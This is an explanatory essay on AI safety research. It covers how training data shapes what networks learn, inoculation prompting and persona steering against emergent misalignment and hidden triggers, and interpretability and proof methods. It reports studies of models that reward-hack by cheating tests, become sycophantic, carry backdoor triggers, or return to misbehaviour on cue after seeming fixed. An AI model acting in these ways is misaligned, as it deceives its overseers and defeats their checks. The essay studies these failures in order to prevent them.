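Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and its loss is a² + b². The settings with a loss below ε form a disc of area πε. Halving ε halves the area, so λ is 1. If b instead has no effect and the loss is a², the settings with a loss below ε form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε. Halving ε then divides the area by √2, so λ is ½. Both networks have two weights, but the second is effectively simpler because one of its weights can take any value.

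Watanabe's main results concern Bayesian inference, which gives every setting of the weights a probability and raises the probability of settings that predict the data well. The probability of a whole region of similar settings depends on its free energy, F:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of training examples and L is the average loss per example. A region's probability is proportional to e^−F, so the region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. The first term penalises errors and the second complexity. Since n grows much faster than log n, complexity matters most when there are few examples.

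Take a simple solution with L = 0.02 and λ = 5, and a complex one with L = 0.01 and λ = 20. With natural logarithms, their free energies are:

| Training examples | Simple solution | Complex solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 54.5 | 148.2 |
| 14,400 | 335.9 | 335.5 |
| 100,000 | 2,057.6 | 1,230.3 |

The simple solution makes twice the error but is far more probable at 1,000 examples. The complex one overtakes it when n / log n reaches the difference in λ divided by the difference in loss, which is 15 / 0.01 = 1,500. That happens near n = 14,400. (The formula leaves out some smaller terms, which would move the crossover a little.)

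If two solutions have the same loss, the first terms cancel and the simpler one is more probable, however much data there is. With 10,000 examples, a difference of 1 in λ makes the simpler solution about 10,000 times as probable.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that training could favour a misaligned solution because it is simpler. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, so a rule that matches them on most training examples may be much simpler than one that matches them on all. Training could then settle on the simpler rule even if only good behaviour fit the data perfectly. More data would eventually favour the better rule, but developers wouldn't necessarily know whether they had used enough. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add that compressing a model to run on a phone or a robot could make the problem worse, because it sacrifices some accuracy for simplicity.

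### Whether training resembles Bayesian inference

Ordinary training follows the slope of the loss from a single starting point rather than using Bayesian inference. It never compares the volumes of two regions, so it might not reach the more probable one. To apply the theory to real networks, researchers have to assume that ordinary training tends to find the solutions Bayesian inference would favour. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) calls this assumption a hypothesis rather than a theorem, but cites some evidence for it.

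Liam Carroll (a co-author of the position paper) and others trained small networks on a task that a network could do either by a general method or by memorising the cases it had seen. The networks first approached the general method, which had the lower estimated λ, and later moved to memorising. The free energy formula gives the same order if more training acts like more examples. This is encouraging evidence, but a resemblance on one simple task doesn't show how closely the training of a large language model follows the theory.

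### Working backwards from structure to data

Wang and Murfet of Timaeus call their method patterning and describe it as the dual, or mirror image, of interpretability. Someone using patterning decides what a network should learn and works out which training data would produce that result, whereas interpretability starts with a trained network and works out what it has learned.

The first step is to measure how the network's structure responds to the data. Physicists use the word "susceptibility" for how much a material's magnetisation changes when they apply a magnetic field. Wang and Murfet's susceptibilities give the change in some measure of a network's structure when the training data shift slightly towards a particular example. They estimate these without retraining the network. Instead, they sample many weight settings close to the trained ones and see how the loss on that example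 varies along with the measure of structure. They collect the results in a table, χ, so that for small changes

change in structure = χ × change in data

The second step is to turn the relation round:

change in data = χ⁺ × wanted change in structure

where χ⁺ is a kind of inverse of χ that picks the smallest suitable change in the data. Suppose, for example, that adding a unit of computer code to the data raises one measure of structure by 2 and another by 1, and that adding a unit of poetry raises both by 1. To raise the first measure by 1 without changing the second, you would add one unit of code and remove one unit of poetry.

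This inversion is much easier than factoring a large number because the relation is linear. But the relation is linear only for very small changes, and a useful change to a dataset may be larger. Some targets are also impossible, because no mixture of the available changes to the data will produce a structure that none of them affects.

### Strengthening and suppressing a circuit

Wang and Murfet first tried to control the induction circuit in a language model with only 3 million weights. If "the cat" has already appeared in a text, this circuit helps the model predict "cat" after the next "the". Earlier work had found that one pattern in the table of susceptibilities linked this circuit to repeated phrases in the data.

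They used that pattern to set how much each word or word fragment counted towards the loss, and trained four models at each of four settings. When the words and fragments most closely linked to the circuit were given no weight, the circuit barely formed. When they were given double or quadruple weight, it formed earlier and more strongly. Normally trained models usually had one induction head, the part that does the copying, and sometimes two. Models trained with quadruple weight often had three.

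The method changed the circuit in the predicted direction, but someone who knew what the circuit did might have guessed that removing repeated phrases would suppress it. Wang and Murfet compared different weights, not different ways of choosing the fragments, so the experiment can't show how much the susceptibilities improved on that guess. Suppressing the circuit also changed the model's response to other patterns, such as word endings and numbers, and led to the highest loss on ordinary text of the four settings. Measuring the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the model.

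### Choosing between two rules for brackets

The second experiment is a better test because the right data were harder to guess. Wang and Murfet used a task from an earlier study, in which small networks classify sequences of up to 40 brackets as correctly or incorrectly nested. For example, "(())" is correct and "))((" is not. The training data contain no sequences like "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A network can therefore classify all the training data correctly by checking the nesting or just by counting the opening and closing brackets. On the withheld sequences, a network that checks nesting rejects them and scores close to 1, while one that counts accepts them and scores close to 0.

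Since both rules fit the training data perfectly, the theory says that the one with the lower λ should win. Wang and Murfet took networks that had already learned each rule and measured how 1,024 training examples affected its λ. Two kinds of example stood out. "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, and they raised the λ of the nesting rule. "Almost equal" sequences have two more brackets of one kind than the other, and they seemed to raise the λ of the counting rule. Wang and Murfet generated thousands more of each kind, made one new dataset with each, and trained 100 networks on every dataset:

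| Training data | Intended effect | Measured effect on λ | Average score on withheld sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | None | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" sequences | Make nesting more complex | Rose for nesting, hardly changed for counting | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" sequences | Make counting more complex | Fell for both, much more for nesting | 0.497 |

All 100 networks trained on the first new dataset learned to count, as the theory predicted. This result is impressive because near misses of correct nesting eliminated the nesting rule, although intuition might suggest they would teach it.

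The second dataset moved the networks towards the nesting rule, as intended, but not for the reason Wang and Murfet expected. They had meant to make the counting rule more complex, but its λ fell slightly. The λ of the nesting rule fell much further, so nesting gained the advantage anyway. They suggest that their changes to the data may have been too large for the linear approximation. The theory was still useful, because the difference between the two λs correctly indicated which rule would become more common. But the calculation used to choose the data did not predict the fall in the counting rule's λ, so a developer who relied on it for a safety-critical model would have got the intended result partly by luck.

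The shift towards nesting was also fairly weak. Nesting is presumably the rule a developer would want, but an average score of 0.497 means many networks still hadn't learned it. So far, patterning has been better at eliminating the right mechanism than at producing it.

Adding sequences such as "))((" to the training data, labeled incorrect, would be enough to teach nesting, but Wang and Murfet deliberately used only examples that both rules classify alike. This restriction matters for safety because developers can't always collect the examples that would separate a good model from a bad one. For instance, they can't safely give an AI real opportunities to seize power and then train it on what it does. A method that influences which mechanism a model learns without such examples would be very useful if it worked on large models.

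### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Inoculation prompting is a much simpler way to influence what a model learns. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinarily the model learns both habits. When they put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before each training example and left it out during testing, the model answered new questions in English, though still often in capitals.

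Their explanation is that the instruction leaves training with less to change. Suppose a model gives a Spanish word a probability of 1%. The loss on that word is −log 0.01, or about 4.6, and training can reduce it by making the model more likely to produce Spanish in every context. If the instruction has already raised the probability to 90%, the loss is only about 0.1, so training can reduce it only slightly.

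The same method worked on emergent misalignment. When the training examples included the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", models trained on insecure code still learned to write it but seldom became misaligned in general. Tan and colleagues also used the method against a hidden trigger like the one in Betley's experiment. They instructed the model to be evil only when the prompt contained an unusual token (a word or other piece of text), and the trigger lost most of its effect even though the instruction didn't identify it. Instructions that didn't mention a trigger worked much less well.

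In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on four other problems. For one, they trained a model with 7 billion weights entirely on programs that cheated by passing the one test shown and failing others. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote correct programs more often than it had before training.

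They also found a way to choose instructions in advance. The instructions that made the original model misbehave most tended to protect it best, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases. In the fifth, no instruction made the original model cheat, so there was nothing to compare. The method can be fragile. In a test on sycophancy, an instruction that began "Behave as if" worked far better than an otherwise identical one that began "Respond as if".

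Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training its own models. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that the method reduced the emergent misalignment caused by reward hacking (exploiting the score instead of doing the task) by 75% to 90%. The method only partly protects against reward hacking itself, according to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026).

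### Persona vectors during training

A persona vector serves the same purpose, using a list of numbers instead of a sentence. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as a steering vector for a character trait, such as sycophancy, that software can extract automatically from a written description of the trait. In preventative steering, developers add the vector during training and remove it afterwards, rather than subtracting it while the model is in use. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training changes the weights less to produce it.

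Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested this on three models with 7 to 14 billion weights. They trained the models on examples of either sycophancy or hallucination. Without steering, this raised the models' scores for the trait from between 4% and 34% to between 89% and 100%. With the strongest steering they tried, the scores were lower, but most were still high:

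| Model | Sycophancy, with steering | Hallucination, with steering | Successful attacks after hallucination training, without steering | Successful attacks after hallucination training, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

The last two columns show how often the models complied with harmful requests on one benchmark. The hallucination vector changed compliance much more than it changed hallucination. Tang and colleagues think that training on the hallucination data had weakened the models' tendency to refuse, and that steering partly prevented this. The side effect was welcome but unintended, and scores for general knowledge and coherence did not reflect it. The sycophancy vector had smaller and less consistent effects. For example, it raised the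 rate of successful attacks on the Llama model from 8.2% to 11.9%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small differences may be due to chance.

Riché and colleagues compared preventative steering with inoculation prompting in nine experiments on models with up to 70 billion weights. On average, neither method clearly beat the other at suppressing an unwanted trait while keeping a wanted one. They also tried their own method, which trains a small add-on to the weights on examples of the unwanted trait, attaches it to the model during the main training, and then discards it. The basic version suppressed unwanted traits more strongly than the other two methods but preserved less of the wanted ones, though the uncertainties were wide.

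The add-on's clearest advantage was with behaviour that no instruction could produce. In one experiment, Riché and colleagues trained a model on French text in a cipher, hoping it would learn to write French but not the cipher. The add-on stopped the model from learning the cipher, while inoculation prompting failed because the model couldn't write the cipher on request.

### Behaviour that returns on cue

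A model that passes the usual tests after one of these treatments may still have learned the unwanted behaviour. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, showed this for the most obvious precaution, mixing bad data with plenty of good data. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation. Its answers to standard questions were misaligned less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate rose to 22.3% when they told it to write its answers as Python code.

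Later training on good data, even 10,000 examples, left the same weakness. OpenAI's quick repair of its misaligned model may therefore have been less complete than it appeared from the test scores. Dubiński and colleagues also revisited the finding that training on insecure code caused no misalignment if the users in the examples asked for the code for teaching. GPT-4.1 trained on those examples did show misalignment, but only when a prompt resembled the ones in its training.

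Inoculated models have a similar problem. A model that learned bad behaviour while instructed to be evil can show it again when a prompt contains a sentence of the same form, even one telling it *not* to be evil. Dubiński and colleagues found that training models on their own answers or including written reasoning reduced this effect but didn't eliminate it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports the same weakness in a version of the method that developers apply earlier in training. The model's misalignment score rose from 0.21 to 0.51 when the prompt mentioned quarantine, a word related to the training instruction.

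Inoculation may therefore affect when a model misbehaves more than whether it has learned to misbehave. In these cases the model has learned a mechanism no one would choose, something like "be evil if the prompt looks like this". Riché and colleagues' basic add-on did better. After removing it, they found no new triggers with either their own prompts or an automated search, though they call the search weak evidence.

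Looking inside the model can help find the cues that bring a behaviour back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared the activations that various prompts produced with those from the inoculated training examples. Prompts with more similar activations tended to bring the behaviour back more strongly, and this similarity predicted its return better than similarity in wording or meaning did. The experiments covered only two behaviours in one family of models, and they don't show that the similarity causes the return.

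### How much explanation each method needs

Inoculation prompting requires no access to a model's internals. Developers need to know which trait they want to prevent and describe it accurately, and the method relies on the model's ability to understand that description. When Tan and colleagues tested a close copy of a successful instruction but left out any mention of errors in the code, it did nothing to prevent misalignment. Researchers still don't fully understand why the method works. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, some researchers attribute part of the effect to having any fixed instruction in training and removing it later. That can't be the whole explanation, because Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions worked much less well.

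Preventative steering requires a little more, because developers need access to the activations and have to choose a layer and a strength. But they don't need to know how the model produces the trait. Someone who knew what else the hallucination vector affected could have predicted the side effects on refusal.

Patterning requires far more understanding than either of the simpler methods. Wang and Murfet needed a theory of learning, a way to measure structure and, for the bracket task, networks that had already learned each rule. They could then influence which rule a network learned, which instructions could not have done because the networks read only brackets. Nobody has compared patterning with the simpler methods on the same task, so its results don't show whether the extra understanding gives better control. The simpler methods have worked, with the faults described above, on models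 thousands of times larger.

Wang and Murfet expect patterning to require less compute relative to training as models grow, because training compute rises faster than the compute needed to measure susceptibilities. Researchers have already measured λ in models with billions of weights. But to use patterning against deception, developers would also have to say which internal structure they wanted to prevent and how to measure it. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that this is difficult, and that the connection between their measurements and safety needs further study.

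## How complete an explanation a guarantee needs

Researchers can use a partial explanation to audit or repair a model, because they can test whether the audit or repair worked. Guaranteeing that the model has no hidden trigger is much harder, because the guarantee has to cover inputs nobody has tried. Researchers therefore need to know that their explanation is true of the network and that nothing they left out could change the result.

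### Testing an explanation by removing the rest

Researchers usually test a circuit the way OpenAI tested the one for quotation marks, by first disabling everything outside it and then disabling only the circuit. To disable a part, they can set its activations to zero or replace them with their averages or with their values on another randomly chosen input.

The choice of replacement value can affect the result. Suppose an activation is always either 10 or −10. Replacing it with its average, 0, gives the rest of the network a value it has never received, so a bad result may only mean that the strange value disrupted the network. A value taken from another input is still 10 or −10, but it is unrelated to the current input. If the network still does the task with that value, it probably wasn't relying on the activation for information.

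*Causal Scrubbing*, a method published in 2022 by the safety research organisation Redwood Research, applies random replacement to every part of an explanation. In one example, a network receives three numbers. Under the explanation being tested, part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B checks whether the second is, and part D outputs whether either check succeeded, while part C and the third number don't matter.

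If this is right, A's activations on the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) should be interchangeable, because both inputs begin with a number above 3. So a researcher can run the network on the first input but give it A's activation from the second. C's activation can come from any input. The algorithm makes as many of these replacements at once as the explanation allows, then measures how much worse the network does. If A also depended on the second number, replacing the 6 with a 0 could reveal it.

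A good causal scrubbing score doesn't prove that an explanation is correct. Redwood Research acknowledges that the method can't rule out every false explanation. The score is also usually an average, so it may not change if the replacements improve some answers and spoil others. Faithfulness, the match between an explanation and what the network does, is better understood as a matter of degree. Geiger (2025) builds this into a general theory that covers causal scrubbing, causal tracing, steering and several other methods.

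### From 26 attention heads to nine connections

The best-known circuit in an ordinary language model completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, gets about 80% of such sentences right, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this ability to 26 attention heads, the parts of the model that carry information from one position in the text to another. They sorted the heads into seven classes, including heads that copy a name to the end of the sentence and heads that suppress the name that has appeared twice.

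They checked whether the circuit did the task about as well as the whole model, included all the parts the model used, and included no unnecessary ones. The results supported the circuit but also showed that something was missing. Leo Gao points out in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that each of these heads has 64 channels and that the explanation leaves out the feed-forward blocks altogether. The explanation is complicated and still incomplete, even though the task is only to choose between two names.

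*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) found much smaller circuits in OpenAI's sparse models, which were trained with most weights forced to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The team wrote 20 simple tasks in Python and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. On average, the circuits were about a sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The circuit for matching quotation marks has 12 nodes (single neurons or channels) and nine connections.

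The test was also somewhat stricter than the one in 2022. The earlier team disabled the rest of the model by replacing its activations with averages over sentences of the same kind. Those averages can still carry information that all such sentences share, such as that the next word should be a name. Gao's team used averages over all the training data, which removes most of this shared information.

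Gao and colleagues also used one of the new circuits to predict a failure. The circuit determines whether a list in Python needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Two opening brackets in 10 words or symbols give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 give only 0.05. So they expected that a long list would make the model close only one bracket, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. This is better evidence than a good score on familiar inputs, because the explanation revealed a fault that nobody had been looking for.

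The comparison with 2022 still makes the newer method look better than it is, because Wang and colleagues explained an existing model, while Gao's team trained new ones to be easy to explain. Gao's team interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. Sparse models are also so inefficient to train and run that the team doubts they will ever match the best ordinary models, and it has had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The team also tried connecting a sparse model to an existing ordinary one to help explain it, but has only preliminary results. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), however, reports that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

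Gao writes that every existing method scores "precisely zero" on the strongest measures anyone can think of, so researchers have to use weaker ones to see any progress. His own team's test is weaker than full causal scrubbing, and neurons picked at random from the team's models are much harder to interpret than the ones in its circuits. Gao finds this encouraging because it gives the field a clear way to improve. But a developer who wanted a guarantee today would have to rely on explanations that fail the strictest tests.

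### Explanations that change with the wording

In ordinary models, researchers mostly read features from sparse autoencoders and similar networks, which only approximate the model. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether the features stay the same when someone rewords a sentence. In one example, the strongest features of a sentence about growing a pathogen culture were about pathogens. After a minor rewording, they were about workplace culture, and an auditor relying on them would have let the request through.

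An overlap score compares the 20 strongest features before and after each change. It is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. Two lists that share 10 features score 10/30, or 0.33. In the worst layer of GPT-2, replacing one word with a synonym could reduce the score for a sparse autoencoder to 0.27, which means that eight or nine of the 20 features remained. When another model rephrased the whole sentence, the score fell to 0.05, or about two features. Other models and other kinds of replacement network scored between 0.37 and 0.70 when one word was replaced with a synonym.

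Some of this instability comes from the model itself. GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next word for 21% of the single-word changes, so even a perfect explanation would have had to change. Ladner and Althoff therefore also calculated a guaranteed limit on how far the autoencoder's output could differ from GPT-2's real activations for any input in a region around a sentence. Retraining the autoencoder to account for this limit lowered the limit by about 90% at one layer. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features could be proven to survive. The method also works on only one layer at a time, because the software that checks such limits can't yet handle a whole language model.

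### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used explanations of how a network works to prove how accurate it is. They trained 151 tiny networks to pick out the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, are few enough to test in full, and the networks were right on 99.92% of them on average.

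Trying every input proves a network's accuracy without requiring any understanding of the network. But it takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations even for these toy models, and would be impossible for a language model. Gross and colleagues wanted a shorter proof, meaning one that takes less computation to check.

They first worked out how the networks do the task. Each network has a single attention head, which gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is one smaller. If the input contains 50 and 40, the 50 gets about 230,000 times as much attention as the 40. The head copies each number in proportion to the attention it gets, so the network nearly always outputs the largest one.

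This explanation shortens the proof in two steps. First, the network only mixes the contributions of the four numbers, so two different distractors can't do more harm together than the worse of them would do if it filled both positions. To show that the network gets (12, 50, 7, 30) right, it is enough to check simpler inputs with the same largest and last numbers, such as (12, 50, 12, 30) and (7, 50, 7, 30). The proof therefore has to consider only inputs with at most three different numbers. Second, attention depends almost entirely on a number's size, so the proof can treat all sufficiently small distractors as a group and assume that the input contains the worst of them.

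| Proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also group the small distractors | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, but ignoring how some of the parts vary together | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Understanding the networks clearly made possible a result that testing can't provide. But even the best of the short proofs is too weak for a safety guarantee. A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy allows mistakes on nearly 790,000 inputs, when the networks actually make about 13,000, and it doesn't identify which inputs they get wrong. The method can cover any kind of performance that someone can define formally, but nobody has a formal definition of deception.

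### What the unexplained part costs

The shorter proofs are weaker because the explanation is incomplete. When researchers test a circuit, they usually replace the other parts of the network with averages or random values. A proof has to hold whatever those parts do, so Gross and colleagues had to assume the worst possible effect from them.

The last two rows of the table show how much a little more knowledge can help. Suppose one part of a network adds y to a score and another subtracts y, where y is either 0 or 10. The total is always 0. If you take the worst case for each part separately, the first adds 0 and the second subtracts 10, so you can guarantee only that the total is at least −10. If you know both parts depend on the same y, you can guarantee 0. Using this kind of knowledge raised the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% without making the proof noticeably longer.

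How faithfully the explanation described the network also mattered. Some proofs replaced the network's whole table of attention scores with a single pattern, that larger numbers get more attention. Networks that fitted this pattern more closely tended to get better guarantees from proofs of the same length. Gross and colleagues therefore suggest that the strength of a guarantee could be used to grade the explanation behind it, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for assessing any mechanistic explanation.

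Errors that look like random noise were the main obstacle. The attention scores come from multiplying several tables of weights together. When Gross and colleagues simplified each table separately, every error was small, but in the worst case the errors could combine into one orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why small errors inside a network don't build up. If they are right, better interpretability may not be able to close the gap between the worst-case error and the real one.

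### Longer networks and weaker bounds

A person had to write each of these proofs for a particular network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to derive one automatically from a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but uses one set of features for many layers at once. The proof follows the crosscoder's error through the network:

error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error at that layer

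K is the most that a layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. If K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the upper limit on the total error is 0.01 after one layer and about 10,486 after 20, even if the real error has hardly grown. The researchers tried the method on a model with 33 million weights that writes children's stories. They got a meaningful limit within a single feed-forward layer but not for the whole model.

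They had expected this, because a crosscoder lists features without explaining how the network combines them. Much of the error came from neurons that respond to several features together. By adding a penalty to the crosscoder's training, they raised the largest feature's share of the typical neuron's input from 30% to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy. That makes the proof's assumptions more realistic, but not enough to give a useful guarantee.

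The same paper reports that a 2025 study of networks trained on problems from group theory, a branch of algebra, used a more detailed explanation to get a stronger guarantee without a longer proof. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) presents algorithms that search for circuits that provably agree with the network throughout a continuous region of inputs, rather than just on the examples tested. The guarantee doesn't apply outside that region, so it would cover a hidden trigger only if the trigger lay inside.

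### A network with 432 weights

The Alignment Research Center, which also funded the work on compact proofs, has published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks that anyone hoping to explain a language model should be able to explain first. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 weights, and several of them find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

The group defines an explanation as a way to estimate a network's performance by reasoning from its weights, without running it on examples. It measures, in bits, how much coincidence the explanation leaves unaccounted for. A fact that had a one-in-two chance of being true adds one bit to the total, and a fact with a one-in-2,048 chance adds 11. An explanation is complete when the total is no larger than the amount of selection that training applied to the network.

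The researchers managed this for a network with 10 weights that compares two numbers. They showed that its answer depends on a few regions, each with a simple rule. The rule is always right in all but two regions, where it is right except when the numbers are almost equal. From this they calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Checking the signs and sizes of the weights took 14 bits, checking the rules in four regions took 4, and the two near-equalities took 22, for a total of 40 bits, which is plausibly how much selection training had applied.

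The researchers think they more or less understand a network with 32 weights as well. They have also put substantial effort into one with 432 weights, which handles lists of 10 numbers and is right 95.3% of the time, but they have worked out what only five of its 16 neurons do. One keeps track of the largest number seen before the latest one, and others record what the largest would be with a particular number removed. Using the same idea, they built a 22-neuron network by hand that is right 99% of the time. They still can't fully explain the trained network, because most of the remaining neurons have too many connections to separate and the small errors in the explanation add up.

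Sampling is a strong alternative to reasoning from the weights. Running the 432-weight network on about 450 random lists measures its accuracy to within roughly a percentage point. The Alignment Research Center would consider it a major breakthrough to do equally well from the weights with the same amount of computation. Measuring average accuracy would hardly justify the effort on its own, but sampling doesn't help with a failure so rare that it never appears in the sample. The center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* proposes to estimate the chance of such a failure from the model's weights and then train the model to reduce it.

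### Whether anyone can rule out hidden structure

The critic who replied to Gao's essay thinks a model is too detailed for anyone to understand fully, and that even a firm answer to one question requires ruling out hidden structure elsewhere. Suppose you had found the circuit that makes a model refuse to help make a weapon. To guarantee that the model always refuses, you would have to show that nothing else in it could override that circuit on any prompt.

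Compact proofs partly overcome this objection. You don't have to explain every part of a network if you can show that the unexplained parts are too weak to matter, as Gross and colleagues did for the parts of their networks that respond to the order of the numbers. This works in a one-layer network, but in deeper networks the limits soon become useless, as the crosscoder proof showed. For now, the objection holds for proofs about language models.

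The critic also considers falling back on heuristic arguments instead of proofs. A heuristic argument assumes that the unexplained parts of a network are unrelated unless someone finds a reason to think otherwise. Suppose 100 such parts can each raise or lower a score by 1, and the model fails if they lower it by 50. A proof has to allow for all 100 parts lowering the score, so it can't rule out failure. If the parts are independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance of failure is about one in 3.5 million. Gross and colleagues also suggest that relaxing proofs in this way might solve the problem of accumulating errors.

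The critic used to be more optimistic about this answer but now thinks the way networks behave makes it hard in practice. Some attention heads push against the right answer, and some parts compensate when researchers disable others. Suppose head A adds 4 to the score of the right answer, while head B subtracts 3 whenever A is active. If you disable A, B stops subtracting and the score falls by only 1, so A looks much less important than it is. An argument that treated the two heads as independent would be wrong. The critic also asks why anyone would still call the research ambitious after giving up on certainty, though the name matters less than whether the arguments work.

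Another commenter defends the ambitious aim. Developers using less ambitious methods tend to find a warning sign and then train or select models to reduce it, which encourages models that hide the sign. A fuller explanation might let developers correct the cause and might be harder for a model to evade. The commenter thinks existing approaches could make useful progress with ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. That is a reasonable argument for funding the research, but it doesn't justify releasing a model now.

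So far, heuristic arguments have given an almost exact result for a network with 10 weights and have roughly matched sampling on one with 32. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports the group's best general result, a method that beats sampling on wide feed-forward networks without running them. Those networks have random weights, as they would before training, and the companion article *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the method will need to handle trained networks to be of practical use. In earlier work on rare outputs, methods that used a model's internals beat simple sampling, according to the talk *Low probability estimation*, but the team then moved to simpler networks to develop the theory. None of this work gives a developer a trustworthy estimate of how often a large trained model would do something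 dangerous.

The assumption of independence is also hardest to defend for trained networks, because training, unlike random initialisation, selects weights that work together. A hidden trigger could make all 100 of the unexplained parts push the same way at once, and the estimate of one in 3.5 million would then be badly wrong. Even an explanation that is complete by the Alignment Research Center's standard accounts for only one measured quantity, such as accuracy. It could leave out a trigger too rare to affect that quantity, so researchers would need to apply the standard to the dangerous behaviour itself.

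## Dangers that remain when the model is understood

Even if researchers understood models well enough for a developer to predict and control everything its model did, the developer would still have to decide what the model should do, and people could still misuse it, connect it to the wrong systems or release it too soon. Research into how models work can also add to the danger, because people can use the findings to make models more powerful or to remove their safeguards.

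### Choosing what a model should do

A company that could set exactly how often its assistant agreed with users might choose flattery, because flattered users come back. OpenAI treated GPT-4o's sycophancy as a fault, but another company might have wanted it. People also disagree in good faith about how an assistant should behave. A patient may want frank answers about a risky drug, while a regulator may want the assistant to refer the patient to a doctor. Researchers can't determine whose wishes should count by studying the network's weights.

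Alignment is one of several goals in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which also include protecting models from theft, preventing their dangerous use (including inside Anthropic) and proposing public policy. The roadmap defines alignment as models not causing harm on their own and behaving in line with the company's Constitution, a document describing how Claude should act. Full control would let Anthropic make Claude follow the Constitution, but the Constitution itself could still be wrong.

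Some harms could occur even if every model did exactly what its owner wanted. The Centre for Future Generations' *We have no Science of safe AI* lists labour market disruption and market concentration among the risks of AI, and adds that limited understanding of the technology makes such risks worse. That may be true, but an employer can replace staff just as easily with a model that is well understood.

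### Safe parts in an unsafe system

Nancy Leveson argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of a whole system and not of its parts. One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which probably crashed in 1999 because of how its legs and software interacted, though both worked as designed. The legs likely jolted their sensors as they unfolded during the descent, which engineers knew could happen. The software would then have treated the resulting signal as a landing, as its specification required, and shut off the engines too early.

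Leveson sees safety as keeping a system's behaviour within safe limits, and she counts operators, managers and regulators as parts of the system. Accidents often happen because whoever or whatever is in control is wrong about the situation, as the lander's software was. To prevent them, engineers have to understand how the parts interact, which they can't learn by studying one part alone.

Anthropic built filters to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon, but for eleven months it didn't run them on its contractors' conversations with the models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Nobody could have learned that the filters were off from even a complete explanation of the model.

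The surrounding system can also make a poorly understood model safe. *AI Safety Is a Category Error* describes a system that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". With outputs this limited, the system can't do much damage, whatever the model computes. An agent that writes and runs its own code has many more ways to cause harm, so its developers need to know more about what it is likely to try.

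### Misuse of a model that works as intended

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply similar reasoning to misuse in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). A phishing email may contain a notice of an urgent deadline and a request to click on a link. The harmful part is the page behind the link, which the model that wrote the email never saw. To prevent this use, the model would have to refuse to write ordinary emails as well.

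Understanding a model better doesn't solve the problem of misuse, because a model can respond only to the information it receives. Suppose 10,000 people ask for the same email in the same words, and ten of them are fraudsters. The model can't tell the fraudsters from the honest users. It can help everyone, including the ten fraudsters, or refuse everyone, including the 9,990 honest users. Even a developer with perfect control over the model can only choose one of these results or a mixture of them.

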